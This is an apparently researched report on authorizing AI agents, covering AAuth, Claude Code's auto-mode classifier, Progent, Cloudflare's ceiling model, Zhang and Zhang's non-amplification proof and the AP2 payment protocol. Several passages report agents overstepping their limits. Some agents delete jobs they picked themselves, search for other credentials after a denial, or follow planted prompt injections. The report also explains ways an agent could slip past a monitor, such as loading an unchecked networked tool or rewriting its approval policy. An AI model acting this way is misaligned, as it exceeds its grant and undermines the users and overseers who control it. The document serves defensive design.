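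Nobody had to list the second supplier in advance, because the person server can assess whether buying 200 sensors for under $5,000 reasonably includes an order from a cheaper firm. According to Hardt, missions are meant for decisions that predefined rules can't capture. But the mission then limits the agent only as well as the approver interprets it. AAuth provides a way to reach an approver, and how often that approver makes mistakes depends on the person or model in that role.

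The design is also still changing. In *AAuth Mission* (April 2026), Hardt had a separate "Mission Authority" approve and enrich the agent's proposal, but in the August draft the person server does this.

### How often people approve prompts

Whether a model should replace a human approver depends partly on how well people do the job. Some of the best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

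Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests they pay more attention to some approval requests than others, though a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

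The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code, who might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the gap between 13.6% and the perfect reviewer in the Progent experiment is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with consent fatigue.

Users also avoid prompts by granting more authority in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. This fits Bucci's argument that constant interruption leads people to grant broad permissions.

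### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model decides whether the agent may act. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and began making it the default on individual and team plans that August. Version 2.1.283 later made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

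Claude Code handles most actions without the classifier. It automatically allows a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and follows narrow permission rules the user has written. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them with version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

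In Claude Code's auto mode, the approving model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results of its calls. A fast first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the same information before deciding.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default blocking rules. They cover actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on code or services the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass review on shared systems. Exceptions allow routine steps, such as installing software the project already lists. By default the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in, but users can add other systems.

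The classifier also treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might have belonged to someone else. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, the user's consent is not enough, and she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

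Anthropic originally measured the classifier's false alarms on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside. Employees had refused the 52 actions at the time, or someone had flagged them afterwards. The full system blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the real overeager actions and 5.7% of the synthetic attempts. The first pass alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls, so adding the second pass reduces interruptions but lets more overeager actions through.

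The 17% figure is the most relevant to unwanted widening, but it comes from about nine misses in a sample of 52. Even if those cases are typical, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

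An outside test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, produced a much worse figure. It used 128 scenarios based on four maintenance tasks, such as restarting a service, and varied how precise the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Claude Opus, with human verification, labelled the 253 resulting actions. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 it should have blocked, or 81%. The preprint *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), which cites the same result, adds that 36.8% of the actions fell outside the classifier's scope. Among the actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was still 70.3%.

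| Test | What it covered | Missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, ordinary work | 10,000 employee tool calls | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, overeager actions | 52 actions from real sessions | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, synthetic attempts | 1,000 attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, comparison with testers | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | – |
| BestHub, maintenance tasks | 253 actions | 81% | 19.8% |

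The figures measure different things, and BestHub says that the 81% does not contradict the 17%. Deliberately vague requests probably produce many more borderline cases than ordinary work does. Together the tests suggest that auto mode handles clearly dangerous commands fairly well and is much less reliable when the user's intent is unclear.

Auto mode did far better than the 1,053 testers on the commands they were shown. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Both failed to stop about 110 others, so adding human approval to auto mode would have helped very little in that experiment.

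Other evidence points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a language model graded the harm, and users who choose manual approval may do different work from those who choose auto mode. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks against the classifier. Anthropic used the results to strengthen it, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

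Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The benefit of automatic review is clearer for OpenAI's agent, Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer. OpenAI updated the reviewer after the test.

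Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that some of its customers do. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks each call by hand when a session can change live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

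### How much should the approver read?

A model that approves requests can be misled, most obviously by the agent making them. An agent that has misunderstood its task, or picked up instructions from a web page, may still give a plausible explanation for needing more access. Anthropic hides that explanation from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic also runs the classifier when an agent hands work to a sub-agent, because the sub-agent receives the first agent's instructions as if a user had written them, and everything it does might otherwise look authorized.

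The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or tool results. If the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the number in a database or made it up. Anthropic tried adding the messages and tool results, but the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

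A similar classifier would have trouble judging the sensor order because it would see the manager's request and an order to a supplier she had never mentioned, but not the $5,200 quote that explains the change. AAuth's person server can pass on the explanation and let the approver question the agent. That should allow better decisions about unfamiliar services, but it also exposes the approver to anything that misled the agent. The supplier signs the resource token, so the agent can't misstate what access the supplier requires, but the signature doesn't verify the agent's reasons for wanting that access.

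Progent lets a model read untrusted results but limits their effect. A model first decides, without reading the latest result, whether an update might be needed. If so, a model then reads the result and writes a proposal, which the solver classifies. When Shi and colleagues ran attacks designed to influence the updates, attack success rose only marginally, even when every expansion was accepted.

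Windley (2026) argues in *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* that language models shouldn't make authorization decisions at all. He thinks they can explain policies and reason about cases, but that enforcement needs consistent results that someone can audit. Auto mode's consent errors support his view. However, a company can't foresee every service an agent will find, and if it tried to write rules that covered them all, those rules would be very broad.

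The two methods can also work together. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, a system that applies the user's standing rules first and sends only the calls those rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. Auto mode has a similar structure. The model then has fewer calls to judge, but those left are the unfamiliar ones, where its judgement is hardest to check.

### Treating a denial as information

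An incomplete rule does less harm if a refusal doesn't end the task. Windley proposes checking every step in an agent's plan against a policy and returning any denial to the agent as information for its next plan. The agent might then choose another method, work with a smaller set of options or ask for help. His follow-up post, *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026), demonstrates this with the agent software OpenClaw and access policies written in the Cedar language.

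Progent and auto mode both give the agent the reason for a block. Progent's error message also repeats the user's original task. Auto mode adds an instruction to look for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually means one retry. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts contained a denial, and the company reports that legitimate work continued without much disruption.

An agent can treat a denial as an obstacle to get around. The office assistant in Vuppala's test found the normal route unavailable and tried to change the permissions directly. In Anthropic's incident log, an agent met an authentication error and began looking for other credentials. Replanning after a denial is therefore safe only if the enforcement point checks the new route as strictly as the old one. Auto mode tells the agent not to work around a block, and it also sets a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.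 After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns the decision to a person, or stops if nobody is present.

Replanning also requires an acceptable alternative. If a policy blocks the second supplier, the purchasing agent can return to the first and negotiate. But if the price stays at $5,200, the agent can't buy the sensors within its authority, so it should report this and ask for more authority.

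### Leaving less to judge

Silverlock argues in *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, that any approver's errors matter less if the agent can do less damage. He observes that much current work tries to make each access decision smarter, and proposes reducing what the agent can do so that fewer decisions need judgement. He compares frequent approval to Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people learned to click through it.

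In his model, someone writes a template for each type of task. When a task starts, the system calculates its ceiling:

ceiling = template ∩ authority of whoever started the task ∩ authority of the agent service,

and policies set by the owners of the data can reduce it further. The agent receives a credential that expires with the task. It can act within the ceiling without asking, and enforcement points in its software and on the network deny everything else. A person approves new or changed templates, and may also have to release a high-risk action that the ceiling already includes. That approval can't raise the ceiling.

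An agent's authority can also shrink during a task. Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet because it can only reduce authority. His example is a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers and posts a summary to a fixed internal channel. At first, the agent can also contact the processor's support desk. When the confidential report arrives, the system withholds it until every enforcement point has removed the agent's access to the processor and the support desk. The agent then reads a ledger entry containing a planted instruction to send the full account history to support. It tries, but the call fails because it no longer has permission, so the protection doesn't depend on an approver recognising the attack or the model resisting it.

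The agent can still post the summary, but only as a status and numerical totals in a fixed format. A task that needs free text would leave more room for a leak. Silverlock accepts that his design can't prevent leaks through an approved destination that an attacker controls, an output format that is too broad or a connection that bypasses the checks. He reports no experiments, so the design's effect on task completion is unknown, but he expects a broad ratchet policy to block harmless actions as well as malicious ones.

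Training could also reduce the number of decisions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* trains agents to propose fewer unnecessary actions that require a lot of authority. This might help with greedy plans, but the system still needs an enforcement point for when the agent makes a mistake.

Silverlock's model is least suited to tasks whose needs become clear only as they run. If the purchasing template names only the first supplier, nobody can add the second during the task. The company may change the template after seeing repeated denials in the log, but the change applies only to later tasks. To buy from the second supplier, the company has to authorize a new task and pass the quote into it under controls at least as strict as before. Authority that the ratchet removes is also gone for the rest of the task. If the agent loses permission to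 contact outside suppliers because it read confidential stock records, even the manager can't restore that permission.

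## A fixed ceiling with authority that can rise beneath it: Zhang and Zhang's model

A company that lets an agent regain lost permissions needs a rule for when that may happen and a limit on how far the agent's authority can grow. Zhang and Zhang's *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, an unreviewed preprint from July 2026, proposes both in a mathematical model, not a working system. In the model, a grant sets a ceiling on the agent's authority that nothing during the task can raise. Below the ceiling, the agent can lose authority and earn it back. The grant also depends on the agent staying close enough to the one the user approved.

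### How an agent outgrows its grant

A user who authorizes an agent approves a particular model with particular instructions, tools and memory. But developers design many agents to change as they work, for example by saving lessons from earlier tasks or installing new tools. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that a user authorizes to diagnose a failed test. The agent later saves some untrusted tool output as a general rule, replaces its local test routine with one that uses the network, and hands the next stage to a sub-agent that releases software. If the session's grant stays in force, the changed agent may inherit access to the network and the release system, even though the user assessed only the earlier version.

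Changes can also affect how much authority the task needs. If the only available test routine starts reporting to a remote service, every plan that includes testing needs network access. A new local routine could remove that need. The need can also change while the model and its tools stay the same, as when an agent moves from testing code to publishing it and then needs permission to write to a shared repository.

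Zhang and Zhang let an agent's authority change with its task, but only beneath a limit that the agent's needs can't affect. Without that limit, the agent would always hold whatever authority its current plan required. An attacker who had planted something in the agent's memory could then change the plan to require more authority, and the system would grant it.

### The ceiling and the clamp

In the model, an effect has a type, such as a payment, and a set of resources it touches, such as a supplier's account. A grant fixes a ceiling B, which is a set of effects, and an initial active authority P<sub>0</sub> inside B. It also fixes what evidence is needed to widen the active authority, and it includes a transition envelope, which lists the changes to the agent or task that leave the grant valid. A monitor outside the agent's control enforces the grant.

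Suppose the manager gives the purchasing agent this ceiling:

B = {read catalogues, arrange shipping} ∪ {pay *s* : *s* is on the finance department's supplier register}.

Both suppliers are on the register, but the agent starts with less:

P<sub>0</sub> = {read catalogues, pay supplier one}.

After finding the cheaper quote, the software running the agent proposes a new active authority. Supplier two also offers a discount for a yearly commitment, so the proposal includes that:

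Q<sub>1</sub> = {read catalogues, pay supplier one, pay supplier two, sign an annual contract}.

The monitor first compares Q<sub>1</sub> with the current authority. If Q<sub>1</sub> were a subset of P<sub>0</sub>, the change would be a narrowing, which the monitor always accepts. Here it adds two effects, so the grant's evidence condition applies. The manager might have required, say, written quotes from at least two registered suppliers. If the evidence is good enough, the monitor applies the clamp:

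P<sub>1</sub> = Q<sub>1</sub> ∩ B = {read catalogues, pay supplier one, pay supplier two}.

The agent can now pay supplier two. The clamp has removed the annual contract because it isn't in B, and would have done so however many quotes there were.

In the detailed version of the model, the evidence must support the whole proposal before the clamp applies. Two quotes may justify paying supplier two but not a yearly commitment. In that case the monitor refuses all of Q<sub>1</sub>, including the acceptable part, and the agent has to try again without the contract.

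As in Progent, a swap counts as a widening, so the agent would also need evidence to exchange the right to pay supplier one for the right to pay supplier two. But in Progent an approver can accept any expansion, while here B limits the authority an agent can gain through evidence. Silverlock's ceiling is just as firm, but his ratchet only removes authority. Under Zhang and Zhang's rule, an agent that had lost the right to pay supplier two could regain it by meeting the evidence condition again.

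### Covering a supplier nobody has found yet

The manager has to fix B before the agent starts looking for suppliers. The blog post *agents dont need your passport they need your authority* points out that permissions listed in advance are a poor fit for agents, because agents discover resources as they work.

A fixed ceiling can cover a service the agent has not yet discovered only by describing a class that includes it, such as "pay any supplier on the register". When the agent finds a new supplier, the monitor checks the register. If the supplier is listed, paying it was already within B and only the active authority has to grow. Otherwise, the agent needs a new grant from the manager.

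The description also needs a test that the agent can't influence. With "Pay any reputable supplier", somebody would have to judge which suppliers are reputable, and a supplier's own claim to be certified might sway that judgement. A register is easier to check, but its contents can change while the wording of B stays the same. If the purchasing agent could add a firm to the register, it could raise its own ceiling, so the rule that nothing in the session may raise B has to protect the register too. The company could test against a copy of the register frozen when the manager issues the grant, or it could accept that finance staff who add a supplier are extending her grant, and give that job only to people entitled to extend it.

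A broader class covers more discoveries but also allows more harm. With 3,000 firms on the register, B would permit payments to all of them for a purchase that requires paying only one. Zhang and Zhang give no general method for choosing the ceiling, and acknowledge that a high ceiling weakens the guarantee while a low one interrupts useful work. The evidence condition can at least keep most of a broad grant inactive.

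### Changes that suspend the grant

The clamp takes no account of who is using the authority, so the transition envelope deals with that separately. The monitor gives each change it observes a label, such as "new tool" or "new model". If M is the envelope and λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>t</sub> are the labels since the manager issued the grant, the grant stays alive only while

{λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>t</sub>} ⊆ M.

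Suppose the manager's envelope allows revised plans and updated price data but not a different model. The agent has just gained permission to pay supplier two when the company moves it to a model from another provider. Its active authority is still {read catalogues, pay supplier one, pay supplier two}, and every one of those effects is inside B. The monitor nevertheless suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, and someone with the authority to do so has to decide what happens next. The manager was willing to let one agent spend the company's money, and a different model may interpret her instructions differently or be easier to deceive. (*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also proposes a ceiling, but narrows the agent's authority after a model change instead of suspending the grant.)

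Switching back to the old model would not restore the grant, because the history still contains the label for the original switch. Zhang and Zhang keep the envelope fixed for a similar reason. If it shrank whenever the agent gave up some authority, a change that was acceptable on Monday could invalidate the grant on Tuesday.

The envelope and the ceiling are independent. A revised plan may stay within the envelope and still lead to a proposal that exceeds B, as the annual contract did. The clamp then trims the proposal without involving anyone. A change outside the envelope stops the agent even if the change requires no new authority.

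Zhang and Zhang list six classes of change that a monitor should watch for.

| Class of change | Examples | Why the grant may no longer fit | Typical response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control state | A new model, revised instructions, a new skill or memory | The agent may choose its actions differently | Reassess the agent and continue only if the envelope covers the change |
| Capability | A new tool, network access or credential | The agent may need or be able to cause different effects | Recalculate the active authority, then narrow it or request a limited grant |
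| Delegation | A new sub-agent, or a new model in an existing one | An agent the user never assessed may use her authority | Restrict the sub-agent to its sub-task |
| Task or phase | Moving from browsing to buying, or from drafting to sending | The next action may have more serious consequences or be harder to undo | Tie authority to the phase and put a check between phases |
| Trust context | Text from a web page or email becomes a lasting instruction | Its author may steer later actions | Track where text came from, limit what the agent stores and review high-impact actions |
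| Enforcement | A new approval policy, sandbox or logging system | The protection that made the grant safe may be weaker | Stop, and accept such changes only from outside the agent's authority |

The classes overlap. If the purchasing agent saves "supplier two is fully certified" from the supplier's website and relies on it in later purchases, both its control state and its trust context have changed. If the agent only read that sentence once to answer one question, the grant might not be affected. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, makes the related point that an update's success on one task shows that it is useful but does not authorize its wider use.

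A change in one of these classes doesn't automatically end the grant, because the response depends on the envelope. Zhang and Zhang compare this with stricter and looser rules. Tying the grant to an exact fingerprint of the agent's state would detect every change but reject many harmless ones. Checking only the list of tools would miss the new model and the move from browsing to buying. Asking the user before each action would catch nearly everything but bring back repeated prompts.

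An envelope works only if the monitor can detect the changes the envelope lists, and some may be undetectable. A company that rents a model over the internet may not know when the provider alters the model. The monitor then has no label to check, so the grant stays in force.

### Why no change to the agent can raise the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang's main theorem, which they call non-amplification, is that an agent cannot use changes to itself to cause protected effects beyond the ceilings its user issued. Protected effects are those the monitor is responsible for, such as payments. For an action *a*, let Req(*a*) be the effects that the monitor has verified *a* is requesting, and Eff(*a*) the effects that *a* really causes. The proof for a single grant takes five steps:

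1. The monitor checks every route to a protected effect, so any such effect must come from an action *a* that the monitor admitted.
2. The action causes nothing beyond what it requested, so Eff(*a*) ⊆ Req(*a*).
3. The monitor admits an action only if the active authority covers the whole request, so Req(*a*) ⊆ P<sub>t</sub>.
4. The initial authority P<sub>0</sub> is inside B, and the clamp keeps every later authority inside B, so P<sub>t</sub> ⊆ B.
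5. Therefore Eff(*a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ P<sub>t</sub> ⊆ B, and the effect is inside the ceiling.

Sub-agents are covered as long as each holds no more authority than the agent that delegated to it, because the delegation chain then leads back to a ceiling the user issued.

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the evidence. Even if an attacker forged every quote, the agent could at most hold everything in B, the limit the manager had already accepted. This makes the evidence condition much easier to design, since a mistake in it can't give the agent authority beyond B. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) likewise claim to guarantee that an agent that learns while deployed stays within what its operator authorized.

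The theorem rests on several assumptions, some of them demanding. Step 1 assumes complete mediation, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. This assumption fails if the agent can cause the same effect by a route the monitor doesn't check. For example, a purchasing agent with access to a browser where a company card is saved could pay a supplier without going through the monitor.

Step 2 is probably the hardest to guarantee. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which an agent may edit code and run tests locally but may not use the network. The software around the agent loads a new tool that can use the network, without updating the monitor. The agent then runs a test in a way that sends the output to an outside server. The monitor admits the request as a local test, which the grant allows. It has followed its rule correctly, but its information about the agent is out of date. The agent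 can repeat this indefinitely, so there is no limit to the number of effects outside the ceiling.

The purchasing agent might run into a similar problem at supplier two's checkout if the supplier changed its ordering service so that placing an order also accepted an annual contract. The monitor would admit the order as a single payment, and the company would end up with the contract that the clamp removed.

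To avoid this, the monitor has to allow for an action doing more than it appears to do. Zhang and Zhang's detailed model estimates everything an agent could achieve through any sequence of permitted actions, and admits an action only if everything in that estimate falls within the grant. No program can calculate this exactly in general, because an agent that can run commands can run any program, and predicting what an arbitrary program will do is unsolvable. The estimate therefore has to err on the high side, so the monitor will sometimes stop harmless work.

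The agent must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. Otherwise, a coding agent with permission to edit configuration files might rewrite the approval policy, and step 3 would no longer hold. This is why the enforcement class in the table requires a complete stop.

If the user has issued more than one grant, the monitor may allow an action only if one of them permits it on its own. Suppose the manager has given the agent one grant for paying sensor suppliers and another for signing contracts with cleaning companies. If the monitor could combine them, it might take "sign contracts" from one and "sensor suppliers" from the other, and let the agent sign an annual contract for sensors.

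Zhang and Zhang also let the monitor check whether an action serves the user's goal. This check may require a model's judgement, but the theorem guarantees the ceiling even if that judgement is wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a purchasing agent paying the right supplier for the wrong sensors.

### Evidence the agent can produce for itself

The ceiling limits what an agent can do even if it satisfies the evidence condition dishonestly. A manager might also hope to reduce risk by starting the agent with permission to pay only supplier one and making it earn the rest of B. Whether this is safer than granting all of B from the start depends on who can produce the evidence.

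Zhang and Zhang analyse this with what they call the escalation closure. It is the smallest collection U of possible authorities that meets three conditions:

1. U contains P<sub>0</sub>, and everything in U is within B.
2. If U contains an authority, it also contains every narrower one.
3. If an agent holding only authorities from U could behave in a way that produces enough evidence for a proposal Q, then U also contains Q ∩ B.

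Combining all the effects in U gives a set called Reach. If the theorem's assumptions hold, every protected effect the agent causes under the grant is in Reach, and Reach is never larger than B.

Suppose the register contains only the two suppliers, and the manager's rule is that three orders without a complaint qualify the agent for one more permission. The agent begins with {read catalogues, pay supplier one}. It can place three small orders with supplier one, which qualifies it to pay supplier two. Three more orders qualify it to arrange shipping, and it then holds all of B, so Reach equals B. An agent under an attacker's control can place six honest orders as easily as any other agent, so the rule limits an attacker no more tightly than the ceiling does.

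Now suppose that arranging shipping also requires a signature from the logistics manager, which the agent has no means of producing. Good behaviour still gets it as far as supplier two, but no further. While the signature is missing,

Reach = {read catalogues, pay supplier one, pay supplier two},

which is smaller than B. Zhang and Zhang conclude that a limit below the ceiling counts as a security limit only if every path past it depends on something the session can't produce for itself. Their examples include an independent evaluation, a fresh human signature and a fixed date.

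Evidence can be unreliable even when the agent doesn't control it. The purchasing agent can't issue supplier two's safety certificate, but the supplier could publish a false one at any time, which would meet the required condition and remove the tighter limit. The signature should come from someone whom neither the agent nor the firms it deals with can influence.

Evidence that an agent can produce for itself is still useful. An honest agent with less authority can do less damage by mistake, and three orders without a complaint may be some evidence of its reliability. Zhang and Zhang want designers to use a rule based on such evidence to reduce ordinary errors, not to defend against attack. The manager should choose B as though the agent will hold all of it from the start, unless an outside condition withholds part of it.

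Zhang and Zhang therefore also object to some "earned autonomy" schemes, in which an agent gains independence through a good record. They accept such schemes beneath a fixed limit. If a good record can remove the last limit, the only guarantee left is that the agent will stay within the highest level its own conduct can reach, whatever its level today.

Active authority also tends to grow over time. The agent may give up permissions at any time, but the basic rules never require it to, and past evidence doesn't disappear. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission the agent has not used for a set number of steps or since the last phase of the task. This reduces what an honest agent holds at any one moment, but it doesn't shrink Reach, because an agent that earned a permission once can earn it again in the same way.

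### No experimental test so far

Zhang and Zhang have not tested the model in an experiment. They state that they have not measured how often an agent's changes make a grant out of date, or how much overhead enforcing their rules would add. They propose a study in which agents do the same tasks before and after controlled changes. It would measure how often the old grant stays in force, how often a changed agent causes an effect outside its original permissions, how often a harmless change suspends the grant, and how often the user has to authorize the agent again.

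Those last two numbers would largely determine whether anyone could use the system. Companies change models and tools often, so an envelope that stopped the agent each time would bring back the interruptions a broad grant was meant to avoid, while one that accepted every update would offer little protection. Zhang and Zhang think the first step is to find out whether the enforcement points in existing products detect changes to the agent at all.

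### When permitted effects add up to a forbidden result

Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only individual effects. Like a Mission, a ceiling can't stop an agent from leaking a secret through a series of permitted steps. Zhang and Zhang leave such leaks to separate controls that track where information goes.

The same weakness affects ordinary operations. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of an agent repairing a failed software release. The agent may select an unreviewed version, and it may direct live traffic to the selected version, but if it does both, it must record a review in between. A list of permitted actions can't express this rule, because each action is allowed on its own and the combination is dangerous only without the review.

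Zhu and Wang built 48 cases in which an agent departed from its task, and paired each with a harmless version. A plain list of permitted actions and a fixed set of permitted effects for each goal both let the agent reach a forbidden state in 33 of the 48. Their own mechanism, which checks every change to the agent's plan against the approved task and takes account of what the agent has already done, prevented all 48 and let all the harmless versions finish. They designed the cases to expose such differences, so 33 out of 48 is not an estimate of how often real agents would fail. They also didn't test Zhang and Zhang's monitor, whose checks on the phase of a task might catch some of these sequences. Still, the result shows that a ceiling made up of individual effects can fail to stop an agent from reaching a forbidden state in many cases.

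Zhu and Wang point out in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) that an agent may produce two modified successors, each of which stays within the envelope and the ceiling. If both inherit the original grant, they can spend its budget twice, just as the purchasing and shipping agents could with copies of one limit. Zhu and Wang call Zhang and Zhang's preprint the "strongest direct predecessor" of their own work on how a single agent keeps its grant, but Zhang and Zhang left open what happens to authority across generations and groups of agents. Zhu and Wang propose a shared ledger that divides an agent's remaining authority among its successors and retires the original in the same step. Their experiments test the ledger, not Zhang and Zhang's model.

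A single purchasing agent can overspend too, because B, like a Mission's max_amount, doesn't account for what the agent has already spent. Zhang and Zhang attach a budget to each grant, but in their detailed model it counts protected actions, not dollars. A budget of one action would prevent a second order, but it would also stop the agent from paying for delivery. The company would still have to keep a running total in dollars. Supplier two could not know about the manager's $5,000 limit.

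## Buying and negotiating within a signed limit: the Agent Payments Protocol

Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol for purchases by AI agents, the manager signs her limit before the agent starts shopping, and the service that holds the company's payment details rejects any payment above it. Supplier two therefore doesn't have to know the limit.

Google launched AP2 in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. Google later donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released version 0.2, which added rules for purchases made when the buyer is absent. An Alliance working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is now developing specifications from AP2 and a contribution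 by Mastercard, so the details may change.

### What the buyer signs and who checks it

AP2 uses two signed records for each purchase. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account. The agent sends this mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it before releasing any means of payment. UCP, a companion protocol for the rest of an online purchase, describes the Checkout Mandate as protecting the business and the Payment Mandate as protecting the funds.

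When the buyer is present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has her approve one finished purchase:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that states the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates for that checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows the mandates to the buyer. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
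4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the cart and passes the token to its payment processor, which confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the checkout the merchant signed. If anyone changes the price or tries to use the payment for a different cart, the hashes won't match. The trusted surface can't contain a language model because, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, preventing prompt injection is infeasible. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker, and all the checks must run in ordinary code.

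A buyer who will be away can't approve a finished cart, so she instead signs "open" mandates, which contain constraints on the purchase, an expiry time and the agent's public key. The agent finds a purchase that satisfies the constraints, signs "closed" mandates for it with its own key, and presents the open and closed mandates together. The merchant checks the cart against the buyer's constraints on items and sellers, and the credential provider checks the payment against her constraints on money. A thief who copied the open mandates couldn't use them without the agent's key.

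Merchants and credential providers treat any constraint they don't recognise as failed. This keeps them from ignoring a limit, as a service that reads only OAuth scopes ignores a Mission's detailed limits. If a merchant can't tell whether a cart satisfies the constraints, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the purchase herself.

### Which terms the buyer can leave open

Open mandates let the agent settle some terms of the purchase within bounds.

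| Term | What the agent may settle | What the buyer's constraint fixes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller | Which listed merchant to buy from | The list of merchants |
| Item | Which acceptable product to choose | The product codes and the exact quantity |
| Price | Any amount within the range | The maximum, the currency and, if she wants, a minimum |
| Total spending | How to spread it over repeated payments | The budget, how often the agent may pay and how many times |
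| Date | When to pay | The earliest and latest dates |
| Payment method | Which listed card or account to use | The list of cards and accounts |

The checks cover only the constraints the buyer included. If the manager lists no merchants, the agent may buy from supplier two, which nobody had heard of when she signed, but also from any other seller that accepts the mandate. AP2's published constraints don't include a class of merchants such as "any supplier on the finance department's register", so to allow a purchase from a seller nobody has found yet, the manager must either leave the choice of merchant open or give a new approval once the seller is found.

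The item constraint makes discovery even harder. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* identifies products by an ID, which will often be a merchant's stock code. The manager would need supplier two's code for the sensor before the agent had found supplier two. She could leave out the item constraint, but then the mandate wouldn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong product.

The quantity has to match exactly, so a cart with 199 sensors fails, and the agent can't split one mandate across two orders. AP2 leaves splitting to future extensions because it would require a way to prevent duplicate orders. AP2 is also unclear about whether the agent may mix products. The test it describes would accept 120 sensors of one acceptable type and 80 of another, but its description of the data field says that exactly one of the acceptable items must be present.

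Price is the easiest term to leave open. With a quantity of 200 and a maximum of $4,400, the agent can pay no more than $22 a sensor on average. If supplier two's price returns to $24, the payment fails, as it would under a Mission entry capped at $4,400.

AP2 defines the price range in whole cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50. The example total budget is 1000.00, and AP2 does not specify whether this is in dollars or cents. If one program wrote the manager's limit as 500,000 cents and another read it as dollars, the limit would be 100 times too high.

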